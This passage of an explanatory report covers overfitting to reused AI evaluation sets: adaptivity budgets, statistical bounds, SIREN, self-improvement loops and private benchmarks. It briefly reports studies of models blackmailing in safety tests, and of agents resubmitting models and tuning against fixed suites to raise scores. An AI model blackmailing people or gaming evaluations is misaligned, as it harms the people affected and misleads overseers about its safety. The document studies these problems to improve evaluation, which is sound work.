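
Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

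Kutasov and colleagues also selected their advice data, trying many versions of their datasets and comparing the results on the same three kinds of dilemma. Training on the advice data didn't include those tests, but the researchers used the test results to help choose the data. The broader assessment is better evidence for the result, provided that it didn't also guide the choice, which the study leaves unclear.

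### Do gains on a suite carry over?

One reading of this evidence is that optimising against fixed tests works. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents that saw only scores found methods that also worked on a new benchmark, in open-ended conversations and on larger models. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support the opposite reading, that good results on a familiar test may mean only that the developer has removed the symptoms the test can detect.

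In both studies, working on a narrow target (one benchmark or one family of scenarios) brought large gains there and little elsewhere. Their results on broad targets conflict less than they may seem to, because the two groups used different tests to look for gains. Chen and colleagues chose held-out tests of the same failure with the same cause. For deception, they tested whether a model lies under pressure but not whether it lies on instruction, which they regard as a different mechanism. A method could pass all of their deception tests and leave the model just as willing to lie when told to. Kutasov and colleagues used an assessment that covers a wider range of behaviour, so it is harder to satisfy with a narrow fix.

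Model size may matter too. In an earlier Anthropic study, from April 2026, automated researchers found a method that worked very well on small models, but gentic.news reports that it brought no statistically significant improvement when the company applied it to a production version of Claude Sonnet. A method that succeeds on a model 4.7 times as large may still fail on a frontier model.

In their one attempt directly on a frontier model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early checkpoint of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version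 of Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues used Petri to guide the search, so it could no longer serve as a held-out audit. The 65% is the best of more than 50 Petri results, and they report no separate test of the winning checkpoint. The real difference from the released model could therefore be larger than seven points. How much larger depends partly on whether Anthropic used similar audits to develop the released version. The result shows that a cheap search can get close to the released model's score on this audit, but it is much weaker evidence that the two models are almost equally safe.

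Neither study separated the effect of luck, which would have required testing the winning models on new items from the benchmarks that guided the search. Most of the gains are too large for luck to explain, and where gains did not carry over, the models seem to have found narrow solutions. Luck is more likely to matter late in development, when the developer has to choose which checkpoint to release from several with almost no recorded failures.

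## Accounting for the adaptivity budget of a reused evaluation set

A log of every use of a safety suite would help outsiders judge the reported figures. Such a log is also useful inside the company, for any evaluation set. An evaluation set's adaptivity budget is the amount of feedback it can give before its scores no longer meet a stated error limit. A team can calculate this budget before the first test, then use the log to track how much is left.

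### What to record

Each query to the evaluation set needs its own log entry. The entry should record the model, the version of the set, the result, everyone who saw the result, any software that acts on it, and the decision that followed. It should also note any earlier use of the same set that helped produce the model.

How much of the budget a result uses depends on how many different results were possible. A score on 5,000 questions can take 5,001 values, so it gives at most log₂ 5,001 ≈ 12.3 bits of information about the set. A pass or fail result gives at most one bit. The table shows an invented log for a set of 5,000 questions in five categories of 1,000 each.

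| Model | Answer | Who saw it | Decision | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overall score | Whole team | Use as baseline | 12.3 |
| B, training stopped early by a fault | Overall score | One engineer | Discard | 12.3 |
| C | Five category scores | Whole team | Add billing questions to the training data | 49.8 |
| C, run again | Overall score | Selection software | Keep | 0 or 12.3 |
| D | Right or wrong on every question | One engineer | Write new training examples | 5,000 |

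Model B belongs in the log even though the team discarded it, because the engineer saw its score, which may have influenced the design of model C. The test would have used none of the adaptivity budget only if it had crashed before returning a result.

If model C always gives the same answers, the team could already have calculated its overall score from the category scores, so the second run adds no information and uses none of the budget. If its answers are partly random, the second score is new information and uses another 12.3 bits of the budget. The agents that resubmitted unchanged safety models in the hope of a better score were making new queries in this sense.

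The item-by-item results for model D use up any reasonable budget. They reveal one bit per question, so by the formula derived below, the error limit would stay near 59 points however many questions the team added. An engineer who needs examples can instead permanently move 50 random questions to the development data and leave the other 4,950 in the set. Taking only questions that the model got wrong would make the remaining set too easy.

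A published score uses the same amount of the adaptivity budget whether ten people read it or ten thousand. Two companies that use the same evaluation set and share nothing each need to count only their own queries. But if one builds on a model the other has published, it also has to count the queries that went into choosing that model. Arora and Zhang point out that information about a test set passes from published models to newer ones in this way. Nobody can reconstruct the full history of queries for an old public benchmark. A team that draws a new evaluation set can start its count from zero, because the new questions played no part in choosing any existing model.

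### Counting possible transcripts

The description-length argument of Dwork and colleagues, which SparseValidate and the Ladder rely on, also works for other kinds of feedback. It counts the possible transcripts, or full lists of answers from the evaluation set, in four steps:

1. Fix everything about the team that doesn't depend on the evaluation set, including its training data, its habits and its random seeds. Its next model then depends only on the answers so far.
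2. List all N transcripts that the testing software could produce.
3. For each one, imagine giving the team those answers, whatever the true results would have been, and note the model it would build. This produces a list of at most N models that doesn't depend on which questions the team draws.
4. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to every model on the list and add up the probabilities.

The real transcript is one of the N, so the real model is on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, its score on n items is therefore within

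ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

of its population score.

Suppose a team makes 50 queries on 5,000 items and sees the exact score each time. Its 50th model can depend on 49 earlier scores, so N is about 5,001^49, or 10^181. (Counting the earlier models as well barely changes this.) At 95% confidence, the limit is

√( (49 × 8.52 + 3.69) / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.205,

or about 21 points.

The one-bit Ladder of Bertran and colleagues, which stops after 50 queries or seven improvements, gives a much lower limit. The first model always counts as an improvement because it has nothing to beat. To describe the transcript up to the j-th improvement, one only has to say which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining j − 1 improvements. The number of possibilities is the binomial coefficient

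N_j = C(49, j − 1).

They divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements. For the first, N is 1 and the limit is 2.4 points. For the seventh, N is 13,983,816 and the limit is

√( ln(2 × 13,983,816 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. These limits cover only the models that set a record, which is enough for a team that will release one of them.

### A budget for 50 queries

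The table applies the same counting argument to other kinds of feedback, always with 50 queries and 95% confidence. All the limits apply to the overall score.

| What the team learns | Limit with 5,000 items (points) | Limit with 500 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 models are finished | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Whether each model is a new best, stopping after seven | 4.7 | 15 |
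| Pass or fail, with no early stop | 6.2 | 20 |
| Score to the nearest point | 15 | 48 |
| Exact score | 21 | 56 |
| Exact scores in five equal categories | 41 | Over 100 |

A limit of 56 points is useless, because a model that scored 80% could have a population score anywhere from 24% to 100%. With one-bit answers and at most seven improvements, the same 500 items narrow the range to between 65% and 95%, which is at least enough to rule out a very bad model.

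A team could also protect itself by using fresh items for every query. A formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) implies that 50 models would then need about 86,000 items, instead of 5,000, for a limit of 4.7 points. But the team would get an accurate score for every model, including those that set no record.

Small gains remain expensive in any case. To bring the one-bit limit down to a single point, the team would need about 110,000 items.

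These limits are guarantees, not forecasts of the error. The 21-point limit allows for every way of turning 49 scores into a model, including ways no team would think of. Even a deliberate majority-vote attack with 49 random guesses would gain only about 3 points on 5,000 yes-or-no questions, and about 10 on 500. In the one-bit agent experiments, the gaps stayed below 2 points. So a team shouldn't subtract 21 points from its score. When the budget runs out, the score may still be accurate, but the team can no longer guarantee that it is within the stated limit.

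Some of the slack in the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for models that are usually right. For one of their image classifiers, which scored about 94% on 5,000 items, the range shrank from 4.7 points above or below the score to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

The team has to set the maximum numbers of queries and improvements before it starts. If it plans for seven improvements and gets only three, it may use the limit of 3.6 points that the plan assigned to the third improvement, but it may not recalculate the limit for a maximum of three, which would give 3.4. The difference is small here, but the proof no longer holds if the team chooses its budget after seeing the results.

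### Other units of account

Bits are only one way to keep the account. The alternatives need different conditions and give different guarantees.

| Unit | What it guarantees | What it requires or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | A low limit if the team fixed its models in advance | Treats a pass mark and a list of every wrong answer alike |
| Bits revealed | A limit for any kind of answer | Becomes very loose when answers are detailed |
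| Improvements | A low limit for record-setting models | The team must learn nothing else from the set |
| Privacy loss | A limit that grows slowly over many noisy answers | Needs added noise and a large set |
| Disagreements, as in Thresholdout | Accurate answers to very many queries | Needs a good first estimate, and noise in the original version |

Counting improvements also assumes a single ranking. If the software reports new bests separately in five categories, with up to seven in each, the limit for 5,000 items rises from 4.7 points to about 9. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* describes the general form of this problem.

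Privacy loss is the natural unit for noisy scores, and the max-information bound of Dwork and colleagues converts it into bits. Suppose the software adds Laplace noise averaging 2 points to each score on 5,000 items. Each answer then reveals at most about 2.4 bits instead of 12.3, and the limit on overfitting after 50 queries falls from 21 points to about 9.5. This limit applies to the chosen model's exact score on the set, which the team can look up after development ends. On 500 items the same noise gives no benefit, because each item has ten times as much influence on the score and the bound allows 10.2 bits for a noisy answer, more than the 9.0 bits for an exact one.

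Thresholdout uses up the budget only when the holdout result disagrees with an earlier estimate, but its published guarantee is far too loose for this example. With 50 queries and at most seven disagreements, guaranteeing an error of no more than 10 points would require about 9 million items.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest counting disagreements without noise, with SparseValidate returning one of several values when a check fails. If it returns the holdout score, rounded to the nearest point, for each of at most seven failures, counting the possible transcripts gives a limit of 7.5 points with 5,000 items and 24 points with 500. This simpler method is the better choice for a small set and a short project.

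### A pass-or-fail budget for software teams

Software developers commonly use continuous integration, in which every change to a program triggers automatic tests. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this for machine-learning models and tracks how often it has used the test set.

The user writes a condition in terms of the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that differ between them. For example, the condition might require the new model to be at least two points more accurate than the old one, with the difference measured to within one point. The user also specifies how reliable the results must be and how many models the set will be used to test. The system calculates how many labelled items are needed, tests each new model, and returns a pass or fail.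 The user decides in advance whether results too close to call count as passes or failures.

The system offers three levels of feedback. The table shows how many items are needed to check with 99.99% reliability that accuracy is above some minimum for 32 models.

| Feedback to developers | Possible histories | Items for a 5-point margin | Items for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, results go to someone else | 32 | 2,536 | 63,381 |
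| Pass or fail until the first pass | 32 | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Pass or fail every time | 2^32 | 6,279 | 156,956 |

Retiring the set the first time a model passes requires no more items than giving no feedback, because developers who are still using the set can only have seen failures. However, developers may need a new set very soon. Renggli and colleagues recommend this option for conditions that models rarely meet, such as a gain of ten points.

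They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 models practical, since two to four engineers could produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. A one-point margin with full feedback requires far more labels. Comparing a new model with an old one requires even more, about 642,000 items by the basic method.

Renggli and colleagues reduce this by relying on successive models usually giving similar answers. If at most 10% of predictions change, the difference in accuracy varies much less by chance, and 67,000 items are enough for a one-point margin with full feedback. Only the items on which the two models disagree need labels. They give a figure of 2,188 labels for each new model, or about three hours of work, but that calculation allows for the chance of error in one test, not across all 32. With 10% disagreement, the 67,000-item set would need up to about 6,700 labels for the first comparison,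 and fewer for later ones if some of the items are already labelled.

The researchers tried the system on eight successive models that one team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. The basic method would have needed 44,268 test items for a two-point margin without feedback, but the improved method could work with the 5,509 available. Under all three conditions they tried, the system's final choice was the seventh model rather than the eighth, in line with the test accuracies. But the developers had received no test results during development, so the trial couldn't show how well the method handles models developed in response to its feedback.

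When the budget runs out, the system sends an alarm that a new test set is needed and can release the old one to the developers. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021), a later overview of the same project, also treats the number of reuses as a budget that the system calculates from the size of the set.

### Medical software that changes after approval

Makers of medical software have a stronger reason to reuse test data because labelled patient cases are scarce. They may also want to update a model often. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers submit a plan for later changes as part of the first review (Diagnostics World News, 2019). Someone still has to check that each change leaves the product safe and effective.

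In 2021, Alexej Gossmann of the FDA and colleagues published a method for reusing test data, based on differential privacy. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which Gossmann co-wrote, says that such methods need either very large test sets or a great deal of noise. It instead limits feedback to one bit, so a developer who proposes a change learns only whether it passed the test.

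Feng and colleagues want to keep the chance of approving even one unacceptable change below a fixed level, such as 10%. With T proposals, the possible sequences of approvals and rejections form a branching tree with 2^T − 1 possible tests. The simplest correction divides the 10% equally among them. For 15 proposals there are 32,767 tests, and each is allowed only about a 0.0003% chance of approving an unacceptable change, so good changes often fail.

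Their first improvement is to recycle a test's allowance, passing it on to later tests when the procedure approves the change. This is safe because the aim is to avoid even one wrong approval. If the change was acceptable, the procedure made no error and can still use the allowance. If it was unacceptable, the series has already failed, and later mistakes don't change that.

Further improvements use the similarity between successive models. One method adjusts for the correlation between changes that the test has rejected in a row. In another, developers write down in advance exactly how they would update the model without seeing any test results. The procedure tests these planned updates but keeps the results hidden. The more closely the real updates resemble the plan, the easier it is to approve good ones. Developers may depart from the plan without losing the guarantee.

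In one simulation, the starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tested 50 proposed changes on the same 100 cases and kept changing the model in any direction that had passed the test. Without a correction for reuse, at least one worse model passed in 75% of 400 runs. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the test results indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 in AUC, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of mistaken passes to the intended 10%.

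A second simulation tested whether good changes could still pass. The developer retrained a model as new data arrived and had 15 tests on a set of 800 cases. With the simplest correction, two changes passed on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, adjusting for correlation to 5, and using a written plan to 5.5. The last approved model averaged an AUC of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with the simplest correction.

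Feng and colleagues also used hospital records to predict dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care patients 30 minutes in advance. The test set had 500 admissions, and the developer could again test 15 changes. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly. This example is closer to real use than the simulations, though the developer's behaviour was still simulated.

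These experiments use numbers of cases that are realistic for medicine, where a general guarantee for exact scores would be useless. The procedure works with these numbers because it reports only whether a change is acceptable. It gives the developer no confidence interval or list of failures to help with the next change.

### When to stop using a set

A team needs stopping rules before its first query, because disappointing results will tempt it to extend the budget. The plan should state the error limit, the confidence level, how much detail each query returns, and the maximum numbers of queries and improvements. The team should stop using the evaluation set to select models when it reaches either maximum, or if someone sees much more than the plan allowed, such as the answers to individual questions.

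Capping the number of queries gives weaker protection on its own. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, written for radiology, suggests either limiting the number of runs or using a different part of the data for each. Parts that don't overlap give each run fresh cases, but if the software draws each part at random from the same pool, cases recur and the scores gradually reveal information about the pool. Limiting runs also gives no useful guarantee if each run returns detailed results.

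A retired evaluation set can become development data, as in the system of Renggli and colleagues. The team then draws a new set from the same source and starts a new log. It doesn't have to carry over the old total, even for models it chose with the old set. But it can't get a new budget by shuffling or renaming the old items.

Cost is the main obstacle to following these rules. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises makers of medical AI, says that replacing a test set could cost a company $100,000 to $500,000, and that many start-ups let engineers open the test data whenever they like and keep no record of when or why they evaluate a model. Innolitics sells help with this problem, so it may exaggerate how common the problem is. Of the queries in a log, those that return results for individual cases and subgroups use up the most of the adaptivity budget. The FDA guidance that Innolitics quotes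 says that companies hoping to reuse test data should control staff access to these results, possibly with a "firewall" between staff and the data.

### Knowledge that nobody logs

People learn about an evaluation set in ways that no log records. An engineer may see three failed questions on a colleague's screen or remember items from an earlier project. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a set can never be a true test set again once information from it has reached the person building the model.

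The transcript count deals with part of this problem because it already allows for every possible reaction to the recorded answers, including anything people remember, discuss or later deduce from them. General knowledge of the subject is also harmless. If engineers know that customers often ask about refunds, that knowledge helps equally with questions outside the set, because it concerns the source of the questions.

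The count fails when developers learn about particular items in some other way. With AI agents, a company can prevent most of these leaks by keeping the items out of the agents' workspace, as Bertran and colleagues did, and by starting each run with a new agent. It can't erase what its employees remember from earlier runs, and few of them would admit to every accidental look at the data.

An incomplete log is therefore better evidence that the budget has been exceeded than that it hasn't. If the recorded queries alone exceed the budget, the guarantee no longer holds. If they don't, the guarantee holds only if nothing important is missing from the log, which is easier to believe when the testing software writes the log itself and developers can't see the test items.

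## Ways to get a trustworthy score after selection

Once a team has used up its adaptivity budget, it can no longer guarantee that its test scores are accurate. To publish a reliable score, it needs data that did not influence its choice of model.

### A fresh set, used once

The simplest method is to freeze the model, draw new items from the same source, and score the model on them once. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as it would to a model fixed in advance, even if nobody kept a log of the earlier tests.

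How many items it needs depends on the purpose of the score. Under the normal approximation, a 95% margin of m for a model with score p takes about

n = 3.84 · p(1 − p) / m²

items. For a score near 80%, that is about 1,000 items for a margin of 2.5 points and 6,100 for one point. If the team wants to know whether the new model beats the old one, it should run both on the same items. When the models are close, the share q of items that exactly one of them gets right replaces p(1 − p) in the formula. If q is 10%, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes about 430 items, and to within one point about 3,800.

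The main drawback of setting questions aside is that they can't help with development. A team that sets aside half of its 1,000 questions has to choose its model using scores whose standard error is 1.4 times as large.

The team must also accept the result rather than test new models on the same questions until one passes. Suppose the team will release a model only if it scores at least 80% on 1,000 fresh questions. A model whose population score is 78% passes about 7% of the time. If the team responds to each failure by building another equally good model and testing it on the same questions, it is using the fresh set for selection, and at least one of ten models will pass about half the time, assuming independent errors.

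The team can decide in advance how many attempts to allow on the fresh set, see only whether each attempt passes or fails, and stop at the first pass. Allowing ten attempts widens the Hoeffding margin from 4.3 to 5.5 points. If the team sees more than pass or fail, or runs out of attempts, it needs another fresh set.

### Choosing and scoring on the same pool

A team with few spare items may want to use them both to make the final choice and to measure the result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this, called SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They designed it for automated searches over prompts, the written instructions a language model receives with each task.

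1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of items that the search never used and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
4. Score every candidate on the second half and average these scores using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
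6. Use a bootstrap over items to calculate a margin of error.

The weight of candidate k is

w_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ),

where s_k is its score on the first half and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. If τ is very small, the leader gets almost all the weight.

The bootstrap calculates how much each item affected the final estimate, directly through the scores on the second half or indirectly through the weights. It multiplies each item's effect by a random number from a normal distribution and adds the results. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of items. The bootstrap resamples items because the ten splits reuse the same items and so are not independent tests.

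SIREN uses smooth weights because picking the leader makes the margin of error unreliable when two candidates are close. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals for the leader's score contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

### Equally good systems, unequal searches

Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems that tested candidates on 500 items. Every candidate had the same population score of about 59.6%. System B always tried three candidates, while system A tried between three and 50. A's best score was too high by an average of 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50. The winner's curse formula gives 1.9 and 4.9 points for independent errors, but these candidates' errors were positively correlated.

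Although neither system was better, A scored higher than B 48% of the time with three candidates and 94% of the time with 50. On average, SIREN's estimate for A was off by at most 0.3 points. SIREN also never declared a false winner, but this is less impressive because it declared a winner only when the two confidence intervals didn't overlap, a much stricter rule than comparing two scores.

### What the MMLU-Pro results compare

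Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They tuned prompts for 11 open models using two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations across the two subjects. Each search used 100 questions, and more than 1,000 others were available for reporting. On average, the ordinary best score was between 1.0 and 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of the reference value in every case.

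SIREN's advantage here is less clear than it looks, because the reference value is the score of SIREN's own weighted mixture of candidates. In these experiments τ was 1, so a candidate that scored 10 points higher than another got only about 11% more weight. The mixture is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, but most developers would release only the best prompt.

The difference can reverse the conclusion about whether tuning helped. For Phi-3.5 on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the default prompt scored 19.2%. SIREN gave 17.4%, which suggests that tuning made the model worse. But the best prompt scored 23.4%, and prompts chosen on one half of the pool averaged 23.5% on the other half, so a developer who released the best prompt would probably have gained about four points.

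In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues judge each method against its own target. By this measure, the average error is 0.22 points for the ordinary best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both correctly identify whether tuning helped in 165 of the 176 cases. But this check treats the available questions as the whole population, so it can't detect luck on those questions. The simulations are better evidence that SIREN removes the winner's curse.

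SIREN's guarantee holds for a given shortlist. If the pool of items is large, the guarantee covers the error from drawing that particular pool, but not how well another run of the search would do. Zhang and colleagues reran one search ten times on the law questions. The first run's mixture scored 0.5 points lower than the average of the single prompts the searches returned, but the 95% interval ran from 3.0 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The guarantee also no longer holds if the team sees the result and resumes the search, because the next shortlist then depends on the pool.

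### When a lucky change becomes the baseline

Some AI systems repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any change that raises their score, so each choice affects the next comparison. Hu and Tang (2026) studied this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, mainly using Alibaba's small open Qwen models. At each step, a model proposed four new versions of its instructions. The loop scored them on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They measured the real gains on 600 other items.

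Let s be the spread of the proposals' true effects and e the chance error in each one's score, leaving out luck that all the proposals share. The best of K proposals then beats the average proposal by √(s² + e²) · E_K in measured score. As with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck:

expected overstatement = e² / √(s² + e²) · E_K.

Suppose the true gains of the proposals have a standard deviation (s) of 7 points, and the measurement error on a 16-item selection set has a standard deviation (e) of 6 points. If we choose the best-scoring of four proposals, its score overstates its true gain by about 4.0 points on average. With 256 items, e falls to 1.5 points and the overstatement falls to about 0.3.

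The formula covers the best proposal whether or not the loop accepts it. Accepted changes tend to have luckier scores, because the loop rejects any that don't appear to help. This effect matters most when real improvements are rare. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were better than the current instructions, depending on the model and task. Among changes accepted at the first step with 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points. Hu and Tang's model, adjusted for acceptance, gave 9.0, but it was off by several points for individual tasks.

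An accepted change becomes the next baseline, and any luck in its score remains as long as the loop uses the same items. Suppose the current instructions have a true accuracy of 50% but got 10 of the 16 selection items right, or 62.5%. A new version with a true accuracy of 56% would typically get nine right, so the loop would reject it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can block real improvements, but it also makes the loop less likely to accept harmful changes.

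Drawing new selection items at every step avoids lock-in but can make the final result worse. In a small experiment with 64 items and three runs of each kind, a loop with new items accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points on held-out data, while a loop that reused its items accepted 16 changes and gained 21.3 points. When most proposed changes are harmful, each new draw gives them another opportunity to score well by chance.

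### Stricter acceptance rules

Hu and Tang then compared four rules for accepting changes, having written down the design and hypotheses in advance:

- **Keep if better.** Accept the best proposal if it scores higher than the current version.
- **Significance test.** Accept it only if the improvement is significant at the 5% level.
- **Select, then confirm.** Choose a proposal on half the items and accept it only if it also wins on the other half.
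- **Bayesian rule.** Use pilot runs to estimate how often proposals help, shrink the measured gains accordingly, and accept a proposal if its estimated gain is still positive.

The table shows the real gain after 20 steps with 16 selection items, averaged over eight runs for each combination. The TREC task is to classify questions, and the Banking77 task is to classify bank customers' messages. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

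| Task and model size | Keep if better (points) | Significance test (points) | Select, then confirm (points) | Bayesian rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better overall. The significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence. Averaged over the tasks, selecting and then confirming gained 1.6 points less than the simple rule, and the Bayesian rule gained 2.1 points less, although chance could explain both differences. The Bayesian rule had done better in an earlier test of single decisions on fresh items. Lock-in may explain part of the change, since it already makes the simple rule more cautious when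 a loop reuses its items.

A larger selection set reduced the overestimate. The simple rule's final score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out score with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The real gains also rose on TREC, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but they did not clearly improve on the other tasks.

Hu and Tang found similar overstatement in GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 45.0 points on TREC, while the real gain was 18.5. With 256 items, they showed a gain of 17.0, and the real gain was 19.0. The small set did not lead to a worse prompt here, partly because testing each prompt on fewer items left room for a longer search. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this finding does not mean they are inflated.

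Scoring on a fresh set of items corrects the reported gain, whichever rule the loop uses. Hu and Tang took 151 runs with 16 selection items and scored the first and current instructions on 64 unused items. This took 128 evaluations per run, a tenth as many as the loop itself used. The gains the loops reported were 10.8 points too high on average, and the fresh items removed this bias. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but the average real gain was 6.2, so 64 items were too few to judge one run. Measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

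### Private and renewed items

The operator of a public benchmark can control who sees the items and how often they are replaced, though it can't make companies freeze their models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does both. In September 2026, it announced that version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index would add private test sets and give more weight to held-out ones "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which leading models had reached the ceiling.

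Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One uses 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, which tests whether models can carry out office work across several business applications. AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, also has a private test set, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 as private. Together, these three make up 35% of the index.

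Keeping the tasks private makes contamination much less likely. But Artificial Analysis runs models through their providers' servers, so the tasks still reach companies that could store them. Private tasks also don't prevent specialisation, because Artificial Analysis publishes an example dataset for AA-Briefcase, and a company can train its models on similar projects.

Keeping a test private also doesn't prevent the winner's curse, which can be large when the test is small. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, so a success rate near 50% could have a 95% margin of error of up to 8.5 points. The index runs each task three times, which reduces the randomness from a model's answers but not from the choice of tasks.

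New items from the same source work like a fresh test set for models that already exist. They protect less against overfitting as companies develop new models in response to the new scores. Scores from before and after the items change are not directly comparable unless the operator reruns the older models on the new items.

### Submission limits and full disclosure

Limiting submissions reduces the effect of luck on the best score, but less than one might expect. For equally good candidates with independent errors, going from 50 submissions to five lowers the best score's expected excess from 2.25 standard errors to 1.16. A limit reduces the gain from the majority-vote attack more, to about a third with a tenth of the queries. It also makes access more equal if it is the same for every company and nobody can get round it with extra accounts. It doesn't prevent private testing on items that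 anyone can download.

Publishing the score of every tested variant lets readers estimate how much selection inflated the winning score, for example with the RULER correction, though it doesn't lower that score. On Chatbot Arena, it would also show which companies had tested the most variants. However, on a fixed test set, the extra scores give other companies more feedback to use in their own models.

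None of these measures deals with specialisation. Detecting that takes a different kind of test, such as the open-ended audits of safety-trained models.

| Remedy | Luck | Specialisation to the test | Contamination | Unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh set, used once | Removes the bias | No effect | Avoids it if the items are new | Removes the extra luck from more attempts |
| SIREN | Removes the bias for a weighted shortlist | No effect | Avoids it if the pool is clean | Removes the extra luck from a longer shortlist |
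| Private items | No effect | Little effect | Prevents it while the items stay secret | No effect |
| Renewed items | Removes past luck | No effect if the items are similar | Removes it until the new items leak | No effect |
| Submission limits | Reduce it | May slow it | No effect | Reduce it if the limits are equal |
| Publishing every variant | Lets readers estimate it | No effect | No effect | Reveals it |
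| A different kind of test | Removes the bias if the test is new | Can detect it | Avoids it if the items are new | No effect on who can afford more variants |
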